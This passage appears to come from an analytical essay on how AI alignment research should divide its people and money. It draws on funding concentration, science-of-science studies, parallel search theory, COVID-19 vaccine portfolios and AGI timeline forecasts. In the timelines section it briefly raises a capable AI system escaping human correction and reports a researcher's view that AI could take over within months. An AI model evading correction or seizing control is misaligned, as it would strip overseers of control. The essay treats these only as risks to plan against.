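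### What a small field loses by splitting

The same 2025 list includes about 620 full-time technical staff at 68 active organisations, compared with an estimated 300 staff in 2022. Staff numbers had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. If that growth continued, there were nearly 800 staff by December 2026. Steady growth at that rate also implies about 3,600 person-years of work up to 2025, which fits Irving's estimate of a few thousand.

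The list probably misses many people. It leaves out researchers whose employers do not call themselves safety organisations, along with many Chinese groups. It counted 10 technical staff at one university centre, but a member of the centre said it had about 18. The 3,813 safety papers of 2025 work out to about six for each person on the list, so many of their authors must work elsewhere. Arb Research gives a much higher figure for iterative alignment, but it uses a broader definition.

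Size affects the cost of splitting mainly through fixed costs. Suppose that every approach needs a certain number of people to build its tools, train newcomers and check results before anyone can make progress. With N people, k approaches and F people's worth of fixed costs for each approach, the number left for research is

`people left for research = N − k × F`

Suppose each approach needs 4 people for overhead, however many researchers it has. In a field of 20 people, one approach leaves 16 for research and four approaches leave 4, a loss of 75 per cent. In a field of 600, going from one approach to four reduces the number of people left for research from 596 to 584, a loss of 2 per cent that alignment could easily bear. If each approach needed 50 people for overhead, because it depended on large experiments with the newest models, the number would fall from 550 to 400, or by 27 per cent.

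Diminishing returns alone would not make a small field lose proportionally more from diversifying than a large one. If progress rises with the square root of the number of people, moving a tenth of them to an alternative slows the leading approach by about 5 per cent in a field of any size. Someone who argues that alignment is too small to diversify therefore needs to say what minimum staff and equipment each approach requires, and these probably differ a great deal. A mathematician may need only colleagues who can follow the argument, while a team that trains large models needs engineers and computers.

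Alignment researchers are also spread unevenly across topics. By the list's rough categories, which put each organisation under a single topic, interpretability had about 120 people, AI control 11 and agent foundations 8. Interpretability could support several approaches, but splitting agent foundations further might leave nobody to check anyone else's work.

Splitting a field into groups can also slow agreement. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* simulated researchers who start in 1 to 15 separate groups, all equally far from the truth, and measured how long three-quarters of them took to get close to it. Fragmented disciplines generally made slower progress. However, the model does not include the risk that everyone depends on a single bad assumption.

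### When AI does the research

Headcount is a weaker measure of a field's capacity once AI systems do some of its research. AI agents have already developed training methods that reduce measurable faults in models, such as sycophancy.

If AI agents can take over more of the work, a small team could run a research programme that would otherwise need dozens of people. Fixed costs would fall, so it would be cheaper to continue a neglected approach. But Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks begin with a question that someone has already chosen. In a field without a paradigm, researchers also have to decide which questions matter and what would count as an answer, and skill at choosing experiments may not help much with that.

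Adding AI researchers also does not necessarily add approaches. The agents in the jailbreak experiment converged on similar ideas, and programs written by a single model often failed together. A thousand copies of the same model might therefore explore a field faster than 600 people but all overlook the same things.

For a field that uses AI heavily, an analyst could replace the headcount with the computing power available to each approach and the number of people who can judge its results. The number of judges may become the tighter limit. If AI systems can pursue twenty approaches but people have time to check only three, the field will have more approaches without being much better at recognising which of them works.

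## Who holds the money and the influence

Someone has to agree to fund an approach before anyone can judge its results, so funding concentration affects which approaches last long enough to produce evidence.

### How a few funders can narrow a field

Suppose a neglected approach deserves support, but any one grantmaker has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing this. Its chance of getting money depends on how many grantmakers there are, whether they think alike, and how many of them have to agree:

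| Who has to agree | Chance if they judge independently | Chance if they all think alike |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 30% | 30% |
| Any one of five funders | 83% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers at one funder | 9% | 30% |

Five funders are better than one only if they make different mistakes. But independent funders also pay for more bad projects. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of funding a worthless project, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. When a field is searching for a single method that works, this mainly wastes money. The problem is more serious for research that could do harm, because the least careful funder decides whether the work goes ahead.

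Researchers also change their plans to suit their funders. Someone who needs two months to write a proposal will usually choose the idea more likely to be funded. The funder then receives few unusual proposals and may conclude that nobody has unusual ideas. If another funder has different tastes, the researcher can take an unusual idea there.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two, which built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. They gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it could work, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He recalled that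 his NIH funding would have ended if the project had failed. People tell this story because the project succeeded, so it shows that reviewers can be wrong about an unusual idea, but not how often they are.

### How a large funder can widen a field

Ten small funders who agree on the best approach may each give it all their money, because none of them is responsible for the whole field. A single funder with the same opinions and ten times the money would have a reason to spread it across several approaches, since the leading approach gains less from the last million dollars than from the first. NIST made a comparable choice in cryptography when it picked a backup algorithm that was less efficient than its first choice but relied on different mathematics.

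A large funder can also be patient. Azoulay and colleagues compared two funders of American biology. The NIH, with a budget of $28.4 billion in 2007, typically paid for a specific project for three to five years and was unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that spent almost $700 million a year, appointed scientists for five years, let them change projects freely, and usually renewed them at least once. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding.

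HHMI ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the rest at the second. Better results significantly improved a scientist's chance of renewal only at the second review, so the institute did tolerate early failure.

The study compared 69 HHMI scientists with 348 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who were weighted to resemble the HHMI scientists as they were before appointment. The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their own earlier work. The gap in results appeared only four or five years after appointment, by which time many NIH grants would already have come up for renewal.

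HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more per dollar than the others. The institute may have been good at picking people who were about to branch out. But if it had only picked future stars, there would be little reason to expect more failures, so the terms of the grants probably mattered too.

NIH reviewers gave HHMI scientists' proposals worse scores than the comparison group's. Azoulay and colleagues think the NIH's reviews discourage exploration, though they accept that scientists with secure funding may have put less effort into these proposals. If they are right about the reviews, HHMI helped biology partly by being a second large funder with different standards.

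### Alignment's funders and their shares

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the funders' shares:

`Herfindahl index = sum over all funders of (funder's money / total money)²`

The index is 1 if one funder provides all the money and 1/N if N funders give equal amounts. An index of 0.25 therefore means the money is as concentrated as it would be with four equal funders.

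No published figures separate funding for alignment from funding for the rest of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors.

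| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| All others listed | $32m | 6% | $138m | 7% |
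| Total | $566m | | $1,852m | |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | | 0.33 | |

In 2025, the money was as concentrated as if just under two funders had given equal amounts, and Coefficient's share alone contributed 0.52 of the concentration index. For 2026, the equivalent is three equal funders. Coefficient's giving more than doubled, but the other funders' giving grew faster.

Both figures are rough, and several corrections would move them:

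- Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) instead gives a total of over $1 billion for technical AI safety, security and training new people, with biosecurity counted separately. It puts the 2025 total for the same work at $351 million, which would lower that year's index to 0.50.
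- Some rows overlap. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is paying $34 million. Counting Moskovitz's part with Coefficient's money raises the 2026 index to 0.35.
- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without that row, the 2026 index would be 0.42.
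- Copying Manifund's table as plain text runs its footnote numbers into the figures, so that Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 appear as 12322.

The most important omission is AI companies' spending on their own alignment teams. If three companies each spent $300 million a year (an invented figure), the 2026 index would fall to about 0.18. But an outside researcher whose idea did not interest those companies could not apply for that money and would still depend on the funders in the table.

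### Money and judgement

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares a dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, but notes that AI safety has several funders. Whether several funders help depends on how many separate judgements they make, which the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, does not measure.

By this index, funding was more concentrated in American biology than in AI safety. The index was about 0.68 in 2007 for the NIH, the National Science Foundation ($6 billion), HHMI and the American Cancer Society ($147 million). That figure counts the National Science Foundation's whole budget, much of which goes to other sciences, but leaves out companies and other charities. However, the NIH divides its decisions among separate panels of scientists, so the same people did not judge every biologist who applied to it.

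Some AI safety funders divide their decisions even further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people each give away roughly $400,000 to $500,000 on their own judgement. If their budgets were equal, the index for that $20 million would be 0.025, although it all counts as one funder in the table. The fund's main round used twelve part-time recommenders in three groups. The organisers had expected one group, the Freedom Track, to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but it recommended $31 million, more than either of the others.

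A few people's judgement affects several rows of the table. A grantmaker at Coefficient wrote in a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that its staff advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. The grantmaker expected a new colleague to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

A reader asked why Coefficient needed more staff when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers could find good organisations to support within a month or two. The author replied that Coefficient already funded many of those organisations, and that there were reasons to doubt some of the others. The two funders' choices therefore overlap only partly, so a neglected approach's chances lie somewhere between the two columns of the first table.

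Coefficient Giving has also made it easier for one enthusiastic grantmaker to get an unusual project funded. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient's thematic teams hedge across different dates by which transformative AI might arrive, and another team plans specifically for the next few years. This deliberately spreads money across possible dates, which is different from spreading it across technical assumptions.

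The grantmaker's post also reports a shift from choosing among applications to deciding what is missing and recruiting someone to start it. Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free staff for this work. Recruiting founders can widen a field, because a funder can start work that nobody has proposed. But the funder has to notice the gap, and recruiting does little for a researcher whose idea the funder has never considered.

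By Manifund's count, such a researcher can send a general application to only six of the thirteen funders, which together expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient also runs open calls on particular subjects, including one for people who want to found AI safety organisations, so an outsider can apply for more than the $142 million.

How much this matters depends on what the approach costs. Eight agent foundations theorists paid $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the expected 2026 total. A single small funder that disagreed with the large ones could sustain the approach. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, already does something similar on a smaller scale. In its first round, it divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants.

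Fewer funders can support an approach that needs large experiments on the newest models. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Irving's organisation, Resolution, is about two and a half times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 115 grants in its 2026 main round. If Coefficient had turned Resolution down, few other funders could have given it that much.

Several funders can make an organisation more secure without adding an approach to the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI argues that this helps protect its independence, which is plausible because it could survive losing one funder. But five funders who each chose a different organisation would probably have supported more approaches.

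### After a leading scientist dies

People can narrow a field without controlling its money. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared the subfields they had worked in with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by nearly 9 per cent. Most of the increase came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took on its mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Non-collaborators also published 38 per cent more papers that reached the most-cited 1 per cent.

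Few of the stars could have kept these people out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders. The increase was larger in the subfields of the most eminent stars, which supports this explanation. A dominant funder could similarly discourage applicants without rejecting anyone.

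Control of funding may still have mattered after a star's death. When the star was among the more eminent, outsiders' papers rose by 19 per cent where the star's collaborators held a below-average share of the subfield's NIH funding, and by 9 per cent where their share was above average. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups of subfields may have differed in other ways.

The deaths redirected the newcomers' research without increasing their total output, because they published less in their previous subfields. Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions, partly because gatekeepers may help a new field by giving it shared assumptions and methods. This could be true of the parts of alignment that lack a paradigm.

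They also expect insiders to keep more control in sciences that depend on expensive, specialised equipment. Experiments on the newest AI models fit that description, since the companies that own the models decide who may examine their internal workings. An outsider might have a better idea for interpreting such a model and enough money to test it, but still need a company's permission.

### Teams that confirm each other's results

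A small group with a lot of influence can also make a field's evidence less reliable. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims, from 3,363 articles, that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. It compared them with a large set of automated experiments measuring how genes respond to thousands of drugs. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

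About 56 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate was 60 per cent for claims where the automated experiments gave consistent results across cell types, doses and times. Among these, claims that rested mostly on a single paper replicated 19 per cent more often than chance, and those with the strongest support, averaging about seven papers, replicated 45.5 per cent more often than chance.

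To compare communities, Danchev and colleagues used the 2,493 consistent claims that had support from more than one paper. They scored the papers on each claim for how little they had in common:

`independence = 1 − average overlap between pairs of papers`

The overlap between two papers is the number of authors they share divided by the number of different authors across both. If each paper has four authors and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or one-third. The same calculation works for methods.

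The odds that a claim would replicate were 6.31 times as high at the highest score for author independence as at the lowest, and 6.30 times as high for independence of methods. If a claim from the least independent group of papers had a 50 per cent chance of replicating, a claim from the most independent group would have an 86 per cent chance. The odds were lower where a few scientists had written most of the papers on a claim.

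Teams that are independent in one respect tend to be independent in others. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, the amount of published support and the dominance of a few authors accounted for most of the effect. The study therefore supports using independent teams more strongly than it supports having the same team use varied methods.

A widely supported claim had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim from a single paper if all its support came from a centralised community. Two papers on the same claim agreed 99 per cent of the time if they shared an author and 89 per cent of the time if they did not. These findings fit the simulations in which sparse networks were more reliable, though here the cause may be unwillingness to publish contrary results more than bad luck.

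On his blog, in *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman raised another possibility, that outside laboratories prefer to work on results that already seem likely to hold generally. True claims would then attract more independent teams without those teams having improved the evidence.

Evans replied that outside laboratories were unlikely to know in advance which claims were right. Danchev argued that if weak claims had stayed with the groups that first made them, those groups' papers should often conflict, but they almost always agree. He accepted that the study shows an association, not a cause. The near-perfect agreement is a good reason to give less weight to repeated confirmation from one group, but it does not rule out Gelman's explanation, because groups could avoid contradicting themselves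 while outsiders also chose the safer claims.

Rzhetsky, Evans and others later reached a similar result for interactions between genes. *Detecting signal from science* (2020) reports that claims were most likely to replicate when socially and institutionally independent researchers had focused on the same question, and it recommends against channelling money into centralised consortia. It checked the claims against the same programme of automated experiments, so any bias in that programme's data would affect both results.

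Neither study measured who paid for the research. The number of funders in a field doesn't determine how many independent teams it has, since one funder can support ten unconnected laboratories and a single group of collaborators can have ten funders. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which teams should check a claim than for deciding how many funders a field should have.

### Whether concentration changes how much diversity a field needs

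Suppose two fields each have five approaches, with the same spread in quality and equally reliable tests, but one field has a single funder and the other has ten. Under the formula for choosing approaches by their test scores, going from five approaches to ten would add 0.38rσ in both fields, where r is the reliability of the test and σ is the spread in quality. The number of funders is not in the formula, but it affects whether anyone pays for the extra approaches and whether they differ enough to be worth having.

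On this reasoning, funding concentration mostly changes how much diversity a field gets, not how much it needs. Evidence from biology broadly supports this. One study found that HHMI's funding terms led scientists to explore more, and another found that the deaths of leading scientists changed who entered a subfield and which ideas they brought. Neither study tested whether a concentrated field would benefit more or less from an additional approach, so the support is indirect.

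Concentration can change the need in two ways. First, an approach may lead a field only because the main funder likes it, and it is then more likely to fail than one that many independent judges chose. Second, concentration can affect r, because results become less reliable if the funder's favourite group does most of the testing. By the formula, each extra approach is then worth less. The field has a greater need for independent teams to check its results, and may have to fund them before it can benefit from more approaches.

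A dominant funder might also respond faster to evidence against the leading approach, because it can move most of the field's money in a few decisions. But it may be reluctant to abandon an approach it has backed for years. None of these studies shows which is more common.

The importance of a difference in funding concentration between fields therefore depends on what the evidence is about. The difference matters less if the evidence shows how much progress came from having more approaches, provided that approaches were tested equally reliably in both fields. It matters a great deal if the evidence shows how much diversity a new grant programme created, because a new funder adds more where there are few others. If each grantmaker independently has a 30 per cent chance of liking a neglected approach, adding a second funder to a field with one raises the approach's chance of support from 30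 to 51 per cent, while adding an eleventh to a field with ten raises it from 97 to 98 per cent.

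## Deadlines

A new funder can start a neglected approach within months, but researchers may then need years to find out whether it works. If a deadline falls within those years, the approach will come too late however good it is. This is a reason to keep people on whatever is closest to being finished. But a deadline is also a reason to start several approaches now, because researchers who wait for the leading one to fail may not have time to try another.

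### Parallel and sequential search

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) studied whether the US Air Force should pay for one design of a new system or several competing ones. He concluded that the case for several is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system, because prototypes are then a cheap way to avoid building the wrong system. This works only if the early stages of development greatly reduce the uncertainty. If they do, Nelson adds, it may even be worth developing several systems completely and then ordering the one with the best combination of performance and production cost.

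Sequential search needs fewer trials on average because it stops at the first success. Suppose three approaches each have an independent 0.3 chance of working. Testing all three at once always takes three trials. Testing them one after another takes 2.19 trials on average, since the second trial happens only if the first fails (probability 0.7) and the third only if both fail (0.49). If there is enough time to run all three trials in sequence, both methods are equally likely to find an approach that works.

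Researchers who test in sequence can learn from one test before they design the next, so they need fewer tests but take longer to finish. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models this trade-off for product designers who want to limit the cost and duration of testing. Parallel testing becomes more worthwhile as tests get slower, and less so as they get more expensive. The best plan can be to test a few designs in each batch and learn from the results before the next.

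Two of their other results bear on alignment. The first is that parallel testing is less attractive when tests are noisy or run under simulated conditions, which agrees with the earlier formula for choosing approaches by their test scores. Alignment researchers who care about future systems can test only under simulated conditions, so they gain less from parallel work than a field with the same deadline and better tests. The second result is that a modular design needs fewer tests, because engineers can test its parts separately. A device with two parts and ten possible designs for each has 100 combinations, but 20 tests are enough if the parts don't affect each other. The layers of an alignment plan might allow the same reduction, unless a capable system could exploit how the layers interact.

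### An example with six years left

If the deadline is six years away and a fair trial of an approach takes three years, there is time for two trials in sequence. If each approach again has an independent 0.3 chance of working, the chance of finding one that works is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Trying three approaches in parallel raises that chance to 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657.

Two trials in sequence would do as well as three in parallel only if researchers learned enough from the first failure to raise the second approach's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.51.

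The figure of 0.657 also assumes that each approach has as many people as a single approach would have had. If the field has a fixed staff, each of the three approaches gets a third of it, and each trial takes longer. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of people, a three-year trial takes 5.2 years and still finishes in time. If the rate is proportional to the number of people, the same trial takes nine years, and the field reaches its deadline without a usable result from any of the three.

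| Years remaining | One after another, whole staff on each | Three at once, if each trial then takes 5.2 years | Three at once, if each trial then takes 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 9 or more | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, splitting the staff is the better plan only if the deadline is between 5.2 and 9 years away and smaller teams lose little speed. With less time, the field should put everyone on one approach. With more time, it can try the three approaches one after another and may not need to run the later trials. So we can't tell whether a deadline favours diversity or concentration without knowing how long a fair trial takes and how much a smaller team slows it down.

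An analyst can measure the pressure of a field's deadline by dividing the time that remained by the time it took to run a fair trial and put the result to use. In the example, six years remained and each trial took three, so the ratio is 2. A field with twenty years left and ten-year trials has the same ratio and is under as much pressure.

### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccine development is the best-known recent case of parallel search under time pressure. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, backed six main candidates. Two used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a protein from the virus. Another two used a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, and the last two contained the protein itself.

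How many candidates should a government have supported? Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, a group of economists that included Michael Kremer, calculated an answer for each country using what they knew in August 2020. In their model, a candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels:

| What has to go right | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| A vaccine against this virus is possible at all | 0.9 |
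| The candidate's technology works | 0.8 for established technologies, 0.6 for RNA, 0.4 for DNA |
| The particular version of that technology works | 0.8 |
| The candidate itself works and its makers can produce it in bulk | 0.5 in final-stage trials, falling to 0.14 before human trials |

A candidate in final-stage trials that used an established technology therefore had a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 29 per cent. An RNA candidate at the same stage had a 22 per cent chance.

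The levels also determine how likely candidates are to fail together. Two candidates that use the same version of an established technology share the first three risks, and the chance that at least one works is 43.2 per cent. If an RNA candidate replaces one of them, the two share only the first risk, and the chance rises to 43.5 per cent. The RNA candidate is less likely to work than the one it replaces, but the pair's chance still rises because the RNA candidate tends to fail for different reasons. No number of candidates could raise the chance above 90 per cent, since there was a 10 per cent risk that no vaccine was possible.

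For the United States, the best portfolio had 27 candidates. It would have cost about $55 billion, or $170 per person, for an expected benefit of $923 per person. Ahuja and colleagues expected only about a fifth of the factory capacity it paid for to end up making a successful vaccine. Poorer countries had less income to protect, so they did best with fewer candidates. Chile's best portfolio had 12. The US number also depended on the assumptions:

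| Assumption | Best number of candidates for the US |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 |
| Factory capacity costs four times as much | 12 |
| Early investment saves six months instead of three | 30 |
| Each candidate is half as likely to fail for reasons of its own | 25 |
| The same, but each version of a technology is twice as likely to fail | 30 |

When the government could spend only half the ideal budget, it supported 18 candidates and still got 84 per cent of the benefit. The first few candidates therefore provided most of the benefit, and supporting several too many or too few would have made little difference.

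The last row of the table tests stronger correlation. Ahuja and colleagues meant to hold each candidate's overall chance of success constant in this test, but their adjustment raised it, so the result is easier to interpret against the row above it than against the baseline. Making whole versions of a technology more likely to fail raised the best number from 25 to 30. A shared failure reduces the value of an extra approach only if that approach is also exposed to it, so a buyer who can choose from many technologies responds by spreading money over more of them.

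The programme succeeded, but the record does not show that it would have failed without diversification. Several vaccines worked, and by January 2021 only one candidate with substantial funding had definitely failed, a University of Queensland vaccine that caused false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues accept that diversification had not been critical so far, and that they may have underestimated the chances of success. But the first two vaccines that US regulators authorised both used RNA, which had never been in an approved vaccine for people and which the model rated below the established technologies. A government that backed only the highest-rated technologies would have left out both.

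Much of the time saved came from a different kind of parallel work. Companies normally wait for a vaccine to pass its trials before they build the factories. In the pandemic, they built them during the trials, at the risk of having to write them off. If a factory takes six months to prepare, building at once saves three months when approval is three months away, and the full six when approval is a year away. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that investing as much as their model recommended would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, a gain worth $167 billion. Alignment researchers could save time in the same way by training people and building tools for an approach before they know whether it works. This would help meet the last condition for diversity to be worthwhile, that enough time remains to switch approaches.

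Ahuja and colleagues also worked out how to fund vaccines that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion. A company with a 20 per cent chance of success will build it in advance only if success pays at least $5 billion, while a company with an 80 per cent chance needs $1.25 billion. A government that cannot tell the two apart has to offer each of them $5 billion to get both to build. It is cheaper to reimburse most of the building costs whether or not the vaccine works, while leaving companies to pay enough that those with hopeless candidates don't take part. By the same reasoning, grants should be cheaper than prizes for sustaining unlikely alignment approaches. However, Ahuja and colleagues warn that research is harder to fund this way than a factory, because its cost is harder to estimate and funders are less able to judge which work deserves support.

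### What made the vaccine case easy

Above all, vaccine developers had trials that identified the winners within months. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and gave about 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. By mid-November, 170 volunteers had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Nobody had to argue about whether the vaccine worked or whether the result applied to the real disease. If governments had chosen among the candidates without such trials, they would have lost most of the benefit of having several.

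Supporting a sixth candidate also did not take people away from the first, because each company had its own scientists and government money helped to pay for additional trials and factories. Alignment is closer to the fixed staff in the example. Funders can hire more people, but experienced researchers take years to train.

Scientists had worked on RNA vaccines for decades before 2020, and they already knew from related coronaviruses which protein to target, so candidates were ready for testing soon after the virus appeared. The case supports testing existing approaches in parallel when time is short. It is much weaker evidence that a field could develop new approaches from nothing under the same pressure.

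The pandemic had no single date after which a vaccine was useless. Every month of delay meant more deaths and economic losses, but a slow candidate that arrived in summer was still well worth having. If alignment's deadline is the moment when people can no longer correct a dangerous system, an approach that is ready a month later may be worth nothing.

### When alignment's deadline might fall

Nobody can know in advance when that moment will come, so people use forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive. These forecasts are an imperfect proxy. A system that is very good at hacking and AI research might escape correction before it is any good at most other jobs. Or people might keep control of systems that outperform them at everything, which would leave researchers more time than the forecasts suggest.

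The forecasts span more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about a system that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. After accounting for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

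People in or close to the AI industry have given much earlier dates. Sam Altman said that OpenAI might have an internal system at the level of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, according to ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* (2026). Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 per cent chance.

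The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its own forecasts forward on 10 November. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80 per cent of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the METR estimate, even the forecaster who expected this soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

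Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the METR estimate is evidence only about how fast AI can automate AI research. People who expect later dates usually think something else will delay progress after that, such as the difficulty of collecting data about other kinds of work, and the estimate gives them no reason to change their minds. The forecasts also differ partly because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about every desk job, while a superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one.

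Recent experience counts against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and the obstacles that limited those effects may also delay AI in passing a test that covers every desk job.

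Forecast dates for AGI also keep changing. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Someone who began a three-year trial in 2023 would have seen the forecasts reverse direction twice before the trial ended.

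Governments or companies could move the actual date too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody slowing it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

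### Which comparator fits which date

The deadline a person expects affects which fields are useful for comparison, because fields differed in how much time they had for trials. The table uses the numbers from the example, in which a three-year trial takes 5.2 years when three teams share the staff.

| Expected date | Years left from December 2026 | What the field has time for | Nearest comparator |
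|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | No three-year trial, only approaches that researchers can test in months | COVID-19 vaccines, if the tests are reliable; otherwise the space probe |
| End of 2034 | 8 | Three trials at once, or two in sequence | Post-quantum cryptography |
| 2050 | About 23 | Seven trials in sequence | Quantum error correction |

Someone who expects highly capable AI in 2027 can learn little from a field that waited 29 years for a decisive experiment. The vaccine programme had the right time scale, but its lesson applies only to approaches that already exist and have a quick, trustworthy test. For an approach without such a test, the closer comparison is the hypothetical space probe, whose engineers did better by staying with their leading approach.

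If the deadline is about eight years away, NIST's search for post-quantum standards is a better guide, since it took about that long and tested several families of mathematics at once. A field with 23 years could try seven approaches in turn and learn from each failure, with a 92 per cent chance that at least one works. The main reason to work in parallel would then be the risk that the date is wrong.

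Few people are certain of the deadline, so they should work out a plan's chance of success for each possible date and average the results. Planning for the average date instead can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a researcher thinks the deadline is equally likely to be four, six or nine years away. The average is just over six years, and with six years left, trying three approaches at once is better than trying them in sequence. But averaging the chance of success over the three dates gives 0.49 for trying them in sequence and 0.44 for trying them at once, because the parallel plan produces nothing if the deadline comes in four years.

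If a policy to slow AI development moved the earliest of these dates from four years to six, the sequential plan would improve to 0.56, but the parallel plan would improve to 0.66 and become the better choice. Advice on diversity can therefore depend on whether such a policy is likely. A pause would also help some approaches more than others, because mathematicians could make full use of the extra years, whereas researchers who need to test a method on a more capable system would have to wait until the pause ended.

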